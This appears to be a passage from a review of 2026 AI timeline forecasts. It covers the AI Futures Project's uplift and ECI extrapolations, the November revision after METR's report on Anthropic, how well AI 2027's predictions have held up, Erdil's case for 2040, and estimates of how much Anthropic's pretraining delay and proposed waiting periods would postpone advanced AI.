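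This last change shows a weakness of the method, which is that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite one would. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways of estimating the date. One extrapolates AI company revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on ECI. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

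In its simplest form, the uplift method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and 20x for an Automated Coder. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives:

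| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift must reach 32x, not 20x | September 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.6 months, not every 5 | Late 2027 |
| Uplift in August 2026 was 1.04x, not 2x | Spring 2030 |

The starting point matters much more than the target, but it is difficult to measure. The 1.04x comes from the bottom of the range in a METR study, which METR thought was biased downward because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported 4x in a survey.

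Kokotajlo found it encouraging that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. That agreement deserves only modest weight, because the same forecasters guessed the required level for each measure. They tried not to look at the results while choosing their estimates, but acknowledged that their existing views might have subconsciously biased them. They were also very uncertain. Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder, for example, ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

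The full model adds the effects of automation, hiring and chip supply on the pace of progress. The August version also simulates training runs, because a software improvement has no effect until a company trains a model with it. Adding training runs made very fast explosions less likely. The model covers only the software loop, so the AI Futures Project's forecasters adjust its output to account for the other two loops. Brendan Halstead thinks that if automated hardware research were included, AI would be quite unlikely to take more than five years to get from the Automated Coder to the level of the best human experts.

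### The November forecast

METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecast less than three months later. METR estimated that progress had doubled and that AI caused about 80% of this, which implies that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will also surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

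They tried several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of each R&D task AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift gained from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
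| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7x effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The earliest date is the least convincing. Filtering the model for a result to which it assigned a very low probability leaves only its most extreme cases. If the model is wrong in some basic way, there is no reason to trust its forecasts in those cases. The date moves later when the cases must also match a second estimate, that AI had sped up progress by 1.2x in May.

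The methods also aren't independent, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. If the true acceleration at Anthropic is near the bottom of METR's range, the case for 2027 is weaker.

In a preliminary analysis, Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about whether their model had failed because of its parameters or its structure. They infer that each additional ECI point must recently have been adding more to research than the last. If so, it was too pessimistic to assume, as the later dates in December 2025 did, that AI would help relatively little before it could do all of the coding. Halstead had pointed to another possible problem in August. The model's inputs dated from the previous December and did not fully allow for a rumoured backlog of pretraining improvements that could make progress unusually fast in 2026. If such a backlog caused part of the surprise, the faster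 pace may not last.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts METR's report as evidence about automating AI research, but not about what comes afterwards. Building AI that surpasses every expert may require data from fields outside AI research, which companies would have to collect more slowly. The AI Futures Project treats that step as more AI research, so evidence of faster research brings forward its dates for both automated AI research and AI that surpasses every expert. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and suggests that many people revised their forecasts in November because they had ignored earlier evidence.

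### How AI 2027 has fared

Many of the scenario's predictions were specific enough to check. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the scenario's quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July. By August their estimate ranged from 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

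The measures behind the average varied widely. According to the blog Second Thoughts, the February figure mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, while the uplift that AI gave to research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. The uplift figure was low partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. AI company revenue was 80% of the predicted level and later exceeded it.

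Some of the descriptive predictions also held up. The scenario put the best Chinese models about six months behind the leading American company's, and the gap measured by ECI is about seven months. Its account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was close to what happened. But the Chinese government does not appear to have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, as the scenario predicted, and AI companies' security was worse than predicted. The scenario's largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

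By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. In February, this measure had been far behind the scenario. AI's contribution may really have grown that quickly, but some of the change probably comes from a difference in method. The February figure was the forecasters' own estimate of uplift in software research, while the later one came from METR's judgement of overall progress at a single company.

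A pace of 70–90% is good compared with other forecasts from the same period. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasters on the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, as did Todd's own forecasts, which assumed that existing trends would continue. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

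### The case for 2040

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil says they disagree mainly about the software loop. A software-only explosion would need gains to continue through many factors of ten while the amount of data, apart from what AI systems generate themselves, stayed roughly fixed. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in this and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, whereas Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

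Kokotajlo replies that fully automated research would probably accelerate a great deal, and that limitations such as AI's need for so much data would then disappear fairly quickly. He and Erdil therefore disagree about whether the software loop can solve the data shortage or could be stopped by it.

The two forecasts are closer than they look from their dates. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. If such an explosion led to full automation, and the remaining 80% of cases had a 37.5% chance of reaching it by 2040, the overall chance by 2040 would be 50%. A median of 2040 is therefore compatible with a substantial chance of an explosion within three years. Most of the difference comes from what each forecaster expects if software alone is not enough. Progress would then depend more on chips, data and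 factories, which take longer to build up.

### Choosing to slow down

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, but companies may choose to go slower. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies should slow down enough to develop it safely. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that the delay is mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident prompted it. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

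Lifland estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues, so the run that starts in January can use everything its researchers have learned since November. A six-week delay could erase much of the company's lead over a rival and still have very little effect on the long-run trend.

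Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. This would lengthen the delay between a better model and faster research, which is the shortest delay in the three loops. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if applied throughout an intelligence explosion, would postpone the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Lifland's estimates for a 60- to 90-day wait are about two months for the first and three and a half to five months for the second.

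Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, much less than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped to gain. Later milestones are delayed more because the wait applies to each new generation of AI models. But the delays don't add up in full, since researchers can keep using the previous generation, which is only slightly worse.
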